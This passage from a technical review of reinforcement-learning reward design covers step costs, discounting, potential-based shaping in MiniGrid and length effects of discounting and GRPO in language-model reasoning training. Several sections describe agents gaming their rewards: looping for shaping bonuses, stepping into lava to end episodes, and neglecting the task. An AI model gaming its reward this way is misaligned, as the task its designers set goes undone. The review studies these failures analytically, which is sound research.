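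This cost applies only if the agent succeeds, so the agent never gains by giving up. Even a success on the last permitted step earns 0.1, while failure earns 0. The step cost can still make an agent take risks. In the running example, an undiscounted agent would earn 1 − 10.8/H on the safe route and 0.9 × (1 − 3.6/H) on the icy bridge, where H is the time limit in steps. The bridge is better for any limit from 4 to 75 steps, and the safe route is better for any longer limit.

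The limit therefore changes the agent's choice even when both routes fit easily within it. A researcher who lowers it from 100 steps to 50 to save computing time would make the agent switch from the safe route to the risky one. Many researchers also train with a discount, which strengthens the effect. At γ = 0.99, the safe route is best only if the limit is at least 296 steps.

An experiment that varies γ in MiniGrid but keeps this reward has two time settings, so its results at γ = 1 do not show how an agent behaves without time pressure.

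### Why a step cost can speed up the search

A step cost can also help an agent that has not yet found the goal. Under a terminal-only reward, a Q-learning agent whose values all start at zero chooses actions at random until it first reaches the goal. Koenig attributes the exponential search times mentioned earlier to this random walk.

Suppose a corridor leads to a goal 20 steps away. In every square, one action moves the agent forward and another sends it back to the start. An agent that chooses at random needs 20 correct choices in a row, which takes about 2.1 million steps on average.

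With a reward of −1 per step, the value of an action changes the first time the agent tries it. If the agent goes back to the start, the value of going back falls from 0 to −1, while the value of going forward stays at 0. An agent that always takes the action with the highest value will therefore go forward next. The penalty gives the agent a rough record of what it has already tried.

Koenig and Simmons (1996), in *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, proved that this change makes the search tractable. Earlier work had concluded that the learning algorithm needed an extra mechanism. Koenig's thesis shows that in deterministic tasks that meet mild conditions, the number of steps needed to first reach a goal grows at most with the cube of the number of states. Discounting the penalties does not affect this bound. Koenig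 shows that, until it reaches the goal, an agent with discounted penalties makes the same choices as one with undiscounted penalties, provided both break ties in the same way and completely replace their old estimates after each step.

Koenig shows that the search is also tractable without the penalty, using a discounted terminal-only reward, if all values start at 1. This is the kind of optimistic start described in connection with shaping, and unlike an undiscounted step cost, it does not change the objective.

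These proofs apply to tables of values. In a neural network, a low value does not reliably show that the agent has tried an action.

### Minus one per step against dense rewards

Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*, tested step costs on agents with neural networks. Their first task was a simulated arm with two joints that has to bring its fingertip to a target, in an easy version with a large target and a hard version with a small one. They compared three ways of rewarding it:

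- a guiding reward, which penalizes the distance to the target at every step and gives 1 for each step inside it, over episodes of 1,000 steps;
- a contact reward, which gives 1 for each step inside the target and 0 elsewhere, also over 1,000 steps;
- a minimum-time reward of −1 per step until the fingertip reaches the target and almost stops there.

Vasan and colleagues trained 30 agents for each reward. All agents used Soft Actor-Critic, an algorithm that adds a bonus for varied actions, with the same settings and γ = 0.99.

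Agents with the guiding reward learned fastest. Those with the minimum-time reward learned slowest, and their progress varied more between runs. But after training, the minimum-time agents reached the target about three times as fast on the easy task and twice as fast on the hard one. They also stayed inside it more than 500 steps longer in 5,000-step tests. On the hard task, they scored better on the guiding reward than the agents trained on it.

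This comparison shows that a dense reward can lead to a worse final policy, but it does not show that the step cost alone caused the difference. The minimum-time task also ends at the goal and requires the arm to slow down, which may have taught the agents to stay inside the target. The guiding reward has neither feature. The comparison also lacked a version that gave a single reward of 1 and then ended the episode. In theory, that version and the minimum-time task would have the same optimal policy at γ = 0.99, as in the task with the unending pit, provided the penalties continue until the agent succeeds.

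Vasan and colleagues made sure that the penalties continue after a timeout, so the agent can't limit its losses by letting the time run out. When the arm runs out of time, they move it to a new starting position but keep the same target, and the episode goes on. They also add a penalty for the time the reset takes. In their example, an agent that times out three times, each after 100 steps, loses 20 for each reset and then succeeds in 25 steps has a total of −385.

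They conclude that the time limit is part of the learning method and that a designer can change it without changing the task. This extends Pardo and colleagues' second case by treating the limit as something to tune. The conclusion is only approximately true here, because a shorter limit causes more resets, each with its own penalty and a new starting position.

### Why early luck predicts success

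When every step costs 1, only the step that reaches the goal differs from the rest, because no penalties follow it. Until an agent reaches the goal, its experience is the same as in a world without one, where every state is worth −1/(1 − 0.99) = −100. An agent that reaches the goal by chance early on can learn from that step.

Vasan and colleagues counted how often an untrained agent, moving at random, hit the target within 20,000 steps. In simulation, the count depended strongly on the time limit. A longer limit gives the agent more time to reach the target by chance, but it can also leave the agent stuck for longer in a useless position. They then trained agents under different limits on four simulated tasks, with 30 runs each, and found that agents learned better under limits that gave more early hits.

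They used these results to choose a threshold of ten arrivals at the goal in 20,000 steps. Their algorithm stores the last 100,000 steps and learns from random batches of 256 steps. At the threshold rate, the stored steps include about 50 arrivals, so about one batch in eight contains an arrival.

They used the threshold to set time limits for four real robots that learned from camera images.

| Robot | Episode ends when | Time limit in steps | Average early hits | Training steps |
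|---|---|---|---|---|
| Create, on wheels | a green note fills 20% of the image | 333 | 18.8 | 100,000 |
| UR5, an arm | a red target fills 1.5% of the image | 150 | 14.4 | 100,000 |
| Vector, on wheels | the charger symbol is central and fills about 25% | 300 | 11.0 | 160,000 |
| Franka, an arm | a bean bag fills 12% of the image | 75 / 150 / 750 | 12.6 / 13.0 / 7.8 | 60,000 |

On the Franka arm, raising the time limit per attempt from 150 steps to 750 made early success rarer, with the number of hits falling from 13.0 to 7.8.

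All four robots learned their tasks, with five training runs each. Vasan and colleagues report training times of two to three hours, but Vector's 160,000 steps at ten per second take 4.4 hours, not counting resets and charging. The other three robots needed at most 75 minutes of movement.

The robot experiments are weaker evidence for the threshold than the simulations. The time limits chosen for Create, UR5 and Vector all gave more than ten hits, so those runs did not test what happens below the threshold. Vasan and colleagues compared the minimum-time reward with a guiding reward only on the two arms. There, the minimum-time agents stayed on the target longer but were only slightly faster, so the large differences seen in simulation did not appear.

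### Which discount works best

In theory, a range of discount factors leads to the right policy, but an algorithm may learn well in only part of that range. In *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, Samiei, Precup and Masset (2026) looked for the best discount factor in MiniGrid tasks with their own rewards. They tried ten values from 0.5 to 1, spaced so that the horizon, 1/(1 − γ), roughly doubled from one to the next. They used Expected Sarsa(λ), which stores its value estimates in a table and uses each new reward to update several earlier steps at once.

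In the main task, the agent had to collect 40 items worth 1 each, in two clusters on a 25-by-25 grid. When the items lay close together, the agent did best at γ = 0.938, a horizon of 16 steps. When they were more spread out, the best value rose to 0.969, a horizon of 32 steps. Each result is an average over ten runs. A higher discount factor also worked better when there were fewer items per cluster.

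The rise from 0.938 to 0.969 is one step on the list of values tested, so it shows a direction but not a precise relationship. The task also has 40 small rewards, so the agent can learn from a nearby item long before it has collected them all. With a terminal-only reward, the value of the goal has to propagate back to the start, discounted at each step.

Another of their tasks is closer to this. The agent earns 40 for reaching a goal and loses 0.1 for each lava cell it touches, with a limit of 2,500 steps. Over five runs, the best horizons were between 32 and 512 steps, or γ between 0.969 and 0.998. The undiscounted setting was not among the best. That fits the theory, in which an undiscounted agent has no reason to hurry, but the experiment can't rule out that the algorithm just learned less well at γ = 1.

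Samiei and colleagues judged agents mainly by their undiscounted return, so discounting helped even though the objective had no discount. This agrees with Dewanto and Gallagher's finding that the best discount for learning can differ from the one in the objective. Samiei and colleagues also found that the best discount changes with the layout of the rewards.

Another experiment used an agent that keeps a separate value table for each discount factor (γ) and learns how much weight to give each one. The agent faced three tasks in a row, including one with a prize of 36 that disappears after a time. It learned to collect the prize in all ten runs, but it was less reliable at collecting the small rewards that remained. In the last task of five runs, it gave most weight to discount factors that did worse when used alone, so tuning γ by hand is still the safer choice when the task is known in advance.

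### Checkpoints that lengthen the path

If a goal is too far away to find by chance, a designer can reward the agent at checkpoints. *Computational Benefits of Intermediate Rewards for Goal-Reaching Policy Learning* (Zhai, Baek and colleagues, 2021) studies checkpoints that an agent can pass only once per episode, such as picking up a key, so the agent cannot collect extra reward by going round in circles. The rewards are not potential-based, since the agent never has to give them back.

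With a terminal-only reward, value iteration spreads the value of the goal back by one step in each round of updates, so a start eight steps away needs eight rounds. If every route has to pass the same checkpoints in the same order, the agent only has to find the next checkpoint. In the worked example, the longest gap is three steps, so three rounds are enough, and the agent still takes the shortest path.

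Experiments in MiniGrid, which again used their own rewards, showed a similar gain. In a maze with a single path, after 36 training episodes, Q-learning found the goal in all 100 runs with checkpoint rewards but in only 10 of 100 without them. In a maze with three routes through locked doors, after 80 episodes, it again found the goal in all 100 runs with checkpoint rewards and in 10 of 100 without them.

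When there are several routes, checkpoint rewards can lead the agent to take a longer one. Zhai and colleagues tested this in a maze whose shortest route took 12 steps and passed the fewest doors. The agent received a reward of 2 for every key and door, and either 10 or 1,000 for reaching the goal, with γ = 0.9. The table gives the average number of steps over 100 runs.

| Training episodes | Steps with a goal worth 10 | Steps with a goal worth 1,000 |
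|---|---|---|
| 50 | 95.5 | 84.4 |
| 150 | 24.7 | 22.5 |
| 750 | 22.9 | 19.4 |
| 1,550 | 23.4 | 13.0 |
| 3,150 | 24.0 | 12.2 |

After 150 episodes, both groups of agents were taking a long route. By the end, nearly all the agents with the larger goal reward had switched to the shortest route, so their detour was a stage in learning. For the agents with the smaller goal reward, the detour was the better choice, because at γ = 0.9 a goal worth 10 loses 2.3 of its value if reached on step 24 instead of step 12, and the extra keys and doors more than make up for this. A goal worth 1,000 loses 225, which is more than all the keys in the maze could make up for.

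More training removes the first kind of detour but not the second, although an observer could not tell the two groups apart after 150 episodes. The deep-learning algorithms that Zhai and colleagues tested, including PPO, showed the same difference between the two goal rewards.

Rewards that the agent can collect repeatedly are riskier. In a small version of Pacman, with 10 for winning and −10 for losing, an agent that also earned 1 per food pellet won 98.4 per cent of its games after 2,500 training episodes. When Zhai and colleagues added 1 for every step it survived, it won 12.9 per cent. It dodged the ghost but neglected the food, and the ghost eventually caught it.

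### Learned rewards with a built-in sign

The sign of the reward per step matters even when no designer chooses it. In adversarial imitation learning, a program called the discriminator learns to tell an expert's actions from the agent's. It outputs a number D between 0 and 1, which is high when an action looks like the expert's. The agent's reward is calculated from D, so the agent should learn to act like the expert.

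Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* that the usual formulas for this reward have a fixed sign. One, −log(1 − D), is never negative and acts like a bonus per step. Another, log D, is never positive and acts like a step cost. Because the agent gets no reward after the episode ends, the first formula encourages it to prolong the episode and the second encourages it to end the episode early, whatever the expert did.

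They illustrate this with an expert that walks from one state to a second and then to the goal. If the agent goes back to the first state once before finishing, half of its actions are the first move, as for the expert, so D is 0.5 for that move. The final move makes up half of the expert's actions but only a quarter of the agent's, so its D is 2/3. With base-10 logarithms, the rewards are 0.30 for the first move, 0.48 for the final move and close to zero for going back. At γ = 0.99, the expert's route has a return of 0.77 and the loop has a return of 1.06, so the agent gets a higher return by looping than by copying the expert.

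In some tasks the wrong reward can look like successful imitation. Kostrikov and colleagues gave the Hopper robot a discriminator that had learned nothing and always output 0.5, which amounts to a constant bonus for staying upright. The agent reached about a third of the expert's score without seeing any demonstrations, and did better than a program trained directly to copy the expert's actions.

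The same formula failed when speed mattered. In one task, a simulated robot arm had to reach a block as quickly as possible. In another, it had to push one block next to another. People had recorded 600 demonstrations in virtual reality. With the positive reward, the agent completely failed to learn the expert's behaviour.

Kostrikov and colleagues solved this by adding an artificial state that the agent enters when the episode ends and never leaves. The discriminator learns a reward for this state from the demonstrations. If the expert finishes quickly, the discriminator scores this state as expert behaviour, and the agent earns a reward on every step after it finishes. The agent no longer loses reward by reaching the goal, and with this change it quickly learned the arm tasks from the same kind of human demonstrations.

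This is still needed with the formula log D − log(1 − D), which can give positive or negative rewards. Early in training, the discriminator easily recognises the agent's clumsy actions, so nearly all rewards are negative. If the agent gets zero reward after the episode ends, it learns to end the episode as soon as possible, before it has learned anything from the expert.

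## Experiments on shaping: the same best policy, different learning

A designer adds a shaping bonus to change how the agent behaves before it finds the best policy. The theorem guarantees that a potential-based bonus does not change which policy is best, but not that the agent will learn faster.

### The bicycle that rode in circles

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a simulated rider to balance a bicycle and then drive it to a goal. They gave the rider a bonus for progress towards the goal, and it learned to ride in a loop and collect the bonus repeatedly.

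The bonus was not potential-based because it rewarded the rider for getting closer to the goal but included no penalty for moving away. Suppose the bonus is 1 for every metre of approach, and the rider makes a circular lap 20 metres across, far from the goal. The rider earns 20 on the half that approaches the goal and loses nothing on the other half, so every lap earns 20. With a potential-based bonus whose potential is minus the distance to the goal, the rider would lose 20 on the second half. Without discounting, every potential-based bonus adds up to zero over a lap, since the lap ends in the state where it began.

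Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues reproduced the loop in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, using a 20-by-20 grid with the goal in the opposite corner. Their agent received a bonus of 1 for every move right or down, with γ = 0.99. It would collect a discounted bonus of about 32 by taking a direct route of 38 moves, but about 50 by stepping right and left forever. Over 50 runs of 100 episodes each, the agent got worse at reaching the goal as training went on. A similar bonus did less harm when the task was to balance a pole for as long as possible, where looping forever is no disadvantage.

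### Four rewards for one maze

Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, compared this kind of bonus with two potentials in MiniGrid. Their agent has to cross a 9-by-9 grid from one corner to the opposite corner. A line of wall or lava with a single opening blocks the way, and its position changes with every episode. Each episode has a time limit of 324 steps, and stepping into lava ends it with no task reward. The agent has no memory and sees only a 7-by-7 or 5-by-5 area of squares.

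The task reward is MiniGrid's usual one, which arrives only at the goal and shrinks with each step taken. Four training rewards build on it:

- the task reward alone;
- a straight-line potential, which is minus the straight-line distance to the goal, scaled to run from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal;
- a shortest-path potential, which does the same with the length of the shortest route around walls and lava;
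- a progress-only bonus, which adds every rise in the straight-line potential and subtracts nothing when it falls.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar used PPO with γ = 0.99 and kept all its other settings fixed. They trained for three million steps per run, with ten random seeds per condition and 160 runs in total, including two variants of the potentials. They registered the conditions, measures and tests before the runs. Their main measure is the success rate averaged over all of training, from 0 to 1. The table gives this score for the lava task and the share of episodes in the first 500,000 steps that ended in lava.

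| Training reward | Score, 7×7 view | Early deaths, 7×7 view | Score, 5×5 view | Early deaths, 5×5 view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| task reward alone | 0.56 | 22.5% | 0.44 | 18.7% |
| straight-line potential | 0.45 | 53.3% | 0.45 | 58.2% |
| shortest-path potential | 0.84 | 28.9% | 0.79 | 43.0% |
| progress-only bonus | 0.00 | 7.7% | not run | not run |

The shortest-path potential beat the task reward alone and the straight-line potential at both view sizes. Its lead over the task reward alone was borderline significant with the larger view (p = 0.0499 after correction for multiple tests) and clearer with the smaller one (p = 0.007). The straight-line potential did no better than the task reward alone.

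The unshaped agents mostly failed because they could not find the opening. After about 100,000 steps they seldom died, but they often ran out of time, and in 88 per cent of those episodes they never crossed the lava line. The shortest-path potential rises along the route through the opening, whereas the straight-line potential rises towards whichever stretch of lava lies between the agent and the goal.

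On the wall task, unshaped agents with the larger view already scored 0.89, so neither potential could raise the score much. With the smaller view, unshaped agents scored 0.94, and adding the straight-line potential lowered this to 0.82 (p = 0.002). Khabibullaev and Dandekar give this result little attention, though it is their clearest evidence that a bonus that preserves the best policy can slow learning.

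None of the 20 runs with the progress-only bonus learned either task. In episodes that ran out of time, the agents collected bonuses of 11.0 to 11.5. Shuttling back and forth over three squares in line with the goal would earn about that much in 324 steps. At γ = 0.99, this shuttling has a discounted return of about 3.5, while going straight to the goal returns less than 2, including the bonus. These agents died least often, but only because they had stopped trying to cross.

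### Why stepping into lava earned a bonus

Both potentials raised the number of early deaths, and the straight-line one more than doubled it. This happened because the potential must be zero wherever an episode ends, and both potentials are negative everywhere else.

The shaping reward is γ times the new potential minus the old one. Halfway to the goal, measured in a straight line, the old potential is −0.5. Lava ends the episode, so its potential is zero, and stepping into it earns 0 − (−0.5) = 0.5. The best step towards the goal raises the potential only to about −0.38, which earns 0.99 × (−0.38) + 0.5, or about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the immediate reward for stepping into lava.

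This advantage disappears over the rest of the episode. Under the shortest-path potential, an agent six squares from the goal also has a potential of −0.5, because the whole route is 12 squares long. If it walks to the goal without turning, it earns six bonuses of between 0.083 and 0.088, whose discounted sum is exactly 0.5. Stepping into lava earns the same 0.5 at once. The discounted shaping total is therefore the same either way, and the task reward makes the goal the better choice.

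PPO's early updates do not reflect this equality. PPO compares the rewards that follow an action with an estimate from a second network, called the critic. A fully trained critic would already include the 0.5 in the value of the agent's current position, so the rewards from stepping into lava would not exceed its estimate. An untrained critic does not include it, and the agent seldom survives long enough to collect the smaller bonuses. The rewards from stepping into lava then exceed the estimate, and PPO makes that step more likely.

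The terminal rule applies to both potentials, so it does not explain why the straight-line potential caused more deaths. A likely reason is that the straight-line potential also draws the agent up to the lava line, while the shortest-path potential leads it to the opening. Khabibullaev and Dandekar used the formula to predict the extra deaths, but they treat the size of the increase as exploratory because none of their registered tests covered it.

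They also tried to keep the agent away from lava by lowering the straight-line potential by 0.118 on every square next to it. This did not measurably change the score, and 56 per cent of early episodes still ended in lava. As with the low potentials on the icy bridge, the penalty is temporary, because the agent loses roughly 0.118 when it approaches the lava and gets it back by stepping in.

### The runs that looped

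With the smaller view on the wall task, three of the ten agents trained with the shortest-path potential never learned and moved in loops until time ran out. The other seven scored between 0.94 and 1.

In the failed runs, episodes that ran out of time received a total undiscounted reward of 2.5 to 2.8, compared with 2.1 for those that reached the goal. Negative potentials can produce this difference because an agent that stays at the start receives 0.99 × (−1) + 1 = 0.01 on every step, or 3.24 over a full episode. Discounting cancels almost all of this gain, but PPO learns from short stretches of experience and from rewards that the software has rescaled.

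Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested this explanation by adding 1 to the potential of every state that does not end the episode. The potential then rises from 0 at the start towards 1 near the goal, and the agent receives a small penalty for standing still anywhere but the start. They reran all ten seeds, and two runs still never learned, one of them with a seed that had failed before. Loops were about as common as before, and the average score was 0.61, compared with 0.65 without the shift and 0.94 without shaping. The bonus for standing still therefore cannot be the whole cause. They suggest that the critic may be unable to learn a potential that depends on a position the agent cannot see, or that the rescaling distorts the bonus, but they tested neither idea.

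The shift also reduced the reward for reaching the goal. One square from the goal, the shifted potential is 11/12, and this is subtracted from the agent's reward on its last step. MiniGrid's reward for reaching the goal is 1 minus 1/360 for each step taken, which falls below 11/12 after step 30. An agent that arrives later therefore receives a negative reward on the step that completes the task. At 500,000 steps, five of the ten agents still succeeded in fewer than 5 per cent of training episodes, compared with three before the shift.

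Khabibullaev and Dandekar did not test the same shift on the lava task, where it would have turned the bonus for dying into a deduction.

### Why a constant matters

A constant added to every non-terminal potential doesn't alter the best policy, but it does alter the first things an agent learns. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, derive the effect for Q-learning. Suppose all action values start at Q₀. The first time the agent tries an action that doesn't end the episode, its new estimate moves towards

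reward + shaping reward + γQ₀

The action's value therefore rises only if the two rewards together exceed (1 − γ)Q₀. The agent tends to repeat the action if its value rises, and tries others if it falls. A useful potential puts steps towards the goal above this threshold and all other steps below it.

With a terminal-only reward of 1 and initial values of zero, these conditions require potentials between 0 and 1. Khabibullaev and Dandekar's original potentials were below that range. Their shifted potential was inside it, but MiniGrid's reward shrinks as the episode goes on, which lowers the upper limit. The comparison is approximate because PPO does not choose actions from a table of initial values.

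Even a perfect potential can fail if it does not suit the initial values. On a 25-by-25 grid, Müller and Kudenko used each state's true optimal value as its potential, so the best action had a shaped reward of zero and every other action had a negative one. With initial values of zero, the agent quickly learned the way to the goal. With initial values of 1 or −1, it had not converged after 100,000 steps. When values start at 1, even the best action loses value the first time the agent tries it, so the agent has to try all the others. When values start at −1, a poor action can gain value on its first trial, and the agent keeps repeating it.

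Since initial values are hard to set in a neural network, Müller and Kudenko recommend shifting the potential instead. To change every ordinary reward by b, the designer adds b/(γ − 1) to the potential of every non-terminal state. In a second grid with a terminal-only reward and γ = 0.95, only the shift that matched the initial values led to the optimal policy within 250,000 steps.

The method is riskier with a step cost. If every step has a reward of −1 and the initial values are zero, the matching shift at γ = 0.95 is −20. Each ordinary step then has a combined reward close to zero, but ending the episode gives a reward of almost 20 wherever the agent is. This also applies when the episode ends at the 250-step time limit, because the potential must be zero there too. Some runs kept returning to the place where time had run out before and never learned to reach the goal. As with the lava,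 negative potentials rewarded the agent for ending the episode in the wrong place.

A shift of this kind worked well in Mountain Car, where a car must rock back and forth to build up speed to climb a hill. The reward is −1 per step, and the potential was the car's speed. Over ten runs with a neural network, the shift that cancelled the −1 per step produced the best policies, and no runs got stuck at the time limit. Khabibullaev and Dandekar's failed attempt does not contradict this result, because their task has no separate reward of −1 per step for a shift to cancel.

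### Bonuses from language and vision-language models

Designers can now ask a language model to write the bonus. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 write reward functions in code from a task description, then used them to train PPO agents. The functions are not potential-based, and Wang and colleagues claim no guarantee for them.

On LavaGap, a small MiniGrid task with lava, agents without shaping succeeded 64 per cent of the time over ten seeds, compared with 38 per cent for agents given a reward that the model wrote in one attempt. Results varied widely between seeds, so the size of the drop is uncertain. A common fault in the model's rewards was what Wang and colleagues call reward flooding, in which repeated small bonuses add up to more than the task reward, much as they did for the bicycle. Another was code that misread the information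 from the environment.

Wang and colleagues therefore ran short training trials and sent the results back to the model with warnings. For example, if the average shaped reward was above 0.5 but the agent succeeded less than 20 per cent of the time, the warning was that the agent might be collecting bonuses without making progress on the task. After up to three revisions, the success rate on a harder task with a key and a door reached 97.6 per cent, compared with 2.3 per cent without shaping. On LavaGap, the success rate with the revised rewards was 54 per cent, still below that of the unshaped agents.

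The warnings themselves may account for little of the gain. Including a fixed list of common faults in the prompt produced much of the same improvement. Wang and colleagues compared the one-shot and revised versions under the same background instructions, using three models on two tasks. None of the six differences remained significant after correction for multiple tests. They score agents by success rate, so we cannot tell from their results whether a bonus has taught the agent a longer route.

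Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, instead built a potential from a vision-language model's judgements. They gave the model pairs of images of a simulated robot arm, asked which showed the arm closer to completing the task, and trained a neural network on the answers to score each image. They then compared adding such scores directly to the task reward with turning them into a potential.

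Over five runs per task, the direct reward helped with opening a window and opening a microwave, but interfered with learning to press a button, turn on a burner and flip a light switch. The potential improved on the unshaped reward in all five tasks. The model's accuracy does not explain where the direct reward failed, because its answers were right 70 per cent of the time for the burner and only 55 per cent for the window, where the direct reward had helped.

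Müller and Kudenko tested how much the potential's accuracy matters by replacing the model with a program that gave wrong answers at a chosen rate. Over 20 runs of a door-opening task, higher accuracy led to faster learning. When every answer was wrong, the agents did worse than unshaped ones at first but eventually overtook them. A potential that always points the wrong way cannot help by guiding the agent towards the goal, so some of the benefit probably comes from making the agent move around more.

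Their setup avoids two of the difficulties in the MiniGrid experiments. The potentials lie between 0 and 0.9, below the goal reward of 1. Episodes always run for a fixed number of steps, so the agent can't collect a bonus by ending one early. The task also gives a reward of 1 for every step the object stays in its target position, whereas a terminal-only task gives a reward only at the end.

### Slow learning is not a counterexample

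The theorem concerns the best policies, and none of these experiments determined whether shaping changed them. An agent that loops for three million steps has not found the best policy, so its behaviour is not evidence against the theorem.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar argue that the guarantee extends to their agent even though it sees only part of the grid. The shaping rewards cancel in every run that reaches the goal or falls into lava, whatever the agent sees. Only runs that hit the time limit leave a remainder, and that remainder changes the difference in return between any two policies by at most about 0.08.

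Khabibullaev and Dandekar's results on learning are harder to generalise, because they tested two tasks on 9-by-9 grids with one algorithm, PPO, and did not tune its settings for each reward. The loops that appeared with the smaller view may be specific to this setup, since their cause is unknown. The bonus for ending an episode in the wrong place is more likely to recur, because it follows from the shaping formula and appeared both when PPO episodes ended in lava and when Q-learning episodes ended at a time limit.

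## Language models rewarded for a correct final answer

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers often train a model to reason by giving it questions with known answers and rewarding it only if its final answer is right. The state is the question plus everything the model has written so far, and each token is a step. The episode ends when the model writes a special end token or reaches a token limit. A checker then gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

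*Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues, 2025) reports that trainers commonly set γ to 1 for these models. The expected return is then the probability of answering correctly within the token limit, so a correct answer gets the same return after 200 tokens as after 2,000.

Nothing in this environment is random, because writing a token always adds that token to the text. For any question, some short string of tokens is the right answer, so an agent with unlimited ability would write it at once. A real model cannot work out most answers in one go, so it needs reasoning tokens. A hasty answer is like the icy bridge, and longer reasoning is like the safe route, provided the extra tokens make a correct answer more likely. Extra tokens can also make a correct answer less likely. Fatemi and colleagues describe dead ends, such as endless repetition, from which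 a model is unlikely to recover.

### Discounting the reasoning

In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues tested whether a discount shortens reasoning without reducing accuracy. They used this reward:

reward = γ^K × (1 if correct, otherwise 0) + formatting reward

K is the number of tokens between the two tags that mark the model's reasoning. The discount does not apply to the final answer or to the reward for correct formatting. Discounting the whole response lowered accuracy on one test by 0.5 to 1 percentage point. The model sometimes left out tags that the checker needed or dropped zeros from long numbers in its answer.

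The training used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to each question and scores each answer by subtracting the group's average reward from its reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. The training also penalized the model for moving too far from a recent copy of itself, because a model that shortens its answers too quickly can lose its ability to reason.

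Shorter answers also give the algorithm fewer tokens to learn from. Where this affected the comparison, Ayoub and colleagues sampled more answers for the discounted model or fewer for the undiscounted one, so that both trained on a similar number of tokens.

They trained two smaller models on GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (competition problems), with limits of 786 and 2,048 tokens. They trained two larger models on part of the DeepScaleR collection, with a limit of 4,096 tokens, and evaluated them on four other mathematics tests. Accuracy is the percentage of questions a model answered correctly on its first attempt.

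| Model | Test | Accuracy, no discount | Accuracy, discount | Tokens, no discount | Tokens, discount | Change in length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K | 91.06 | 91.07 | 218 | 170 | −22% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MATH | 64.80 | 64.55 | 491 | 385 | −22% |
| Llama 3 8B | GSM8K | 80.87 | 81.07 | 125 | 109 | −13% |
| Llama 3 8B | MATH | 24.48 | 24.75 | 328 | 258 | −22% |
| Phi-4 | AMC 2023 | 51.00 | 61.00 | 1,134 | 716 | −37% |
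| Phi-4 | AIME 2025 | 14.00 | 19.33 | 1,264 | 800 | −37% |
| Phi-4 | Minerva | 28.46 | 29.85 | 554 | 318 | −43% |
| Phi-4 | Olympiad | 36.91 | 35.67 | 1,060 | 708 | −33% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AMC 2023 | 50.00 | 59.50 | 737 | 582 | −21% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AIME 2025 | 10.00 | 10.67 | 891 | 700 | −22% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Minerva | 27.21 | 27.43 | 522 | 437 | −16% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Olympiad | 35.13 | 34.76 | 798 | 684 | −14% |

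Answers got shorter in every row, and accuracy stayed about the same or rose in most. The results for the smaller models are more reliable because they average three training runs with ten evaluations each. The larger gains are less certain because AMC 2023 usually has 40 problems in these comparisons, so a gain of ten percentage points is about four problems.

Ayoub and colleagues also chose γ in a way that favoured this result. They tried several values, kept only those whose training accuracy was at least as high as without a discount, and reported the one with the shortest answers. A discount that reduced training accuracy therefore could not appear in the table. But the test scores show that accuracy also matched on other questions.

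The paper does not state the values of γ used for the table. They must be much closer to 1 than in a small grid, because a reward of 1 for a correct answer after 1,000 reasoning tokens would be discounted to only 0.00004 at γ = 0.99, compared with 0.90 at γ = 0.9999.

### How far length can fall

Ayoub and colleagues claim that each question has its own threshold length, and that answers can be shortened to that length without losing accuracy but start to become less accurate below it. Their theorem on Blackwell-optimal policies supports part of this claim by showing that a weak enough discount does not reduce an optimal policy's accuracy. The theorem does not establish how many tokens such a discount saves.

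In the most direct test, Ayoub and colleagues used a small model, Qwen3 1.7B, on GSM8K. They raised the limit to 1,536 tokens because the model's answers often ran too long, then varied γ. Lower values reliably shortened the answers but could also reduce accuracy. This confirms that shortening answers eventually makes them less accurate, at least for one model on fairly easy questions, but it does not show where that point lies for any single question.

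Average accuracy over many questions would probably decline gradually as γ falls, without a sharp threshold. Suppose a model has an 80 per cent chance of being right and could spend another 300 tokens checking its work. If checking raises the chance to 95 per cent, it is worthwhile at any γ above about 0.9994. If checking raises it only to 82 per cent, γ has to be above about 0.99992. As γ falls, the model should therefore drop the least useful checks first, so the first losses in accuracy would be small and hard to distinguish from variation between runs.

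GRPO's scaling makes the effect of γ harder to predict. Suppose the model gives two correct answers to an easy question, using 200 and 300 reasoning tokens. Their rewards are 0.980 and 0.970 at γ = 0.9999, and 0.819 and 0.741 at γ = 0.999. GRPO subtracts the average reward and divides by the standard deviation, so the scores are +1 and −1 in both cases. On questions the model always gets right, a weak discount therefore produces the same scores as a strong one. If both answers are wrong, both rewards are 0 and the discount has no effect.

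### How training code can price length

Training code can also favour answers of certain lengths, even when the reward contains no discount or penalty. In its original form, GRPO gives every token in an answer the same score, then divides by the number of tokens in that answer. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, showed that this division penalises long wrong answers less per token than short ones.

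Suppose a model gives four answers to a question, two right and two wrong. The average reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so each right answer scores +1 and each wrong answer −1. One wrong answer has 100 tokens and the other has 1,000. Dividing each score by the answer's length gives −0.01 per token for the short wrong answer and −0.001 per token for the long one.

An algorithm that follows the reward correctly would apply the full −1 to every token of a wrong answer, because it lowers the probability of an answer by lowering the probability of each token in it. With the division, both wrong answers still have a total of −1, but each token in the long one gets only a tenth of the penalty that each token in the short one gets, so training discourages the long answer less. With two right answers of the same lengths, the short one would get ten times as much encouragement per token.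 The division therefore favours short right answers and long wrong ones.

Liu and colleagues found the same division in five open-source training libraries that used PPO, although PPO's published formula does not include it. They suspect that programmers carried it over from an earlier stage of training, where all texts have the same length and the division only changes the scale. In reinforcement learning, answers differ in length, so the division changes their relative weight.

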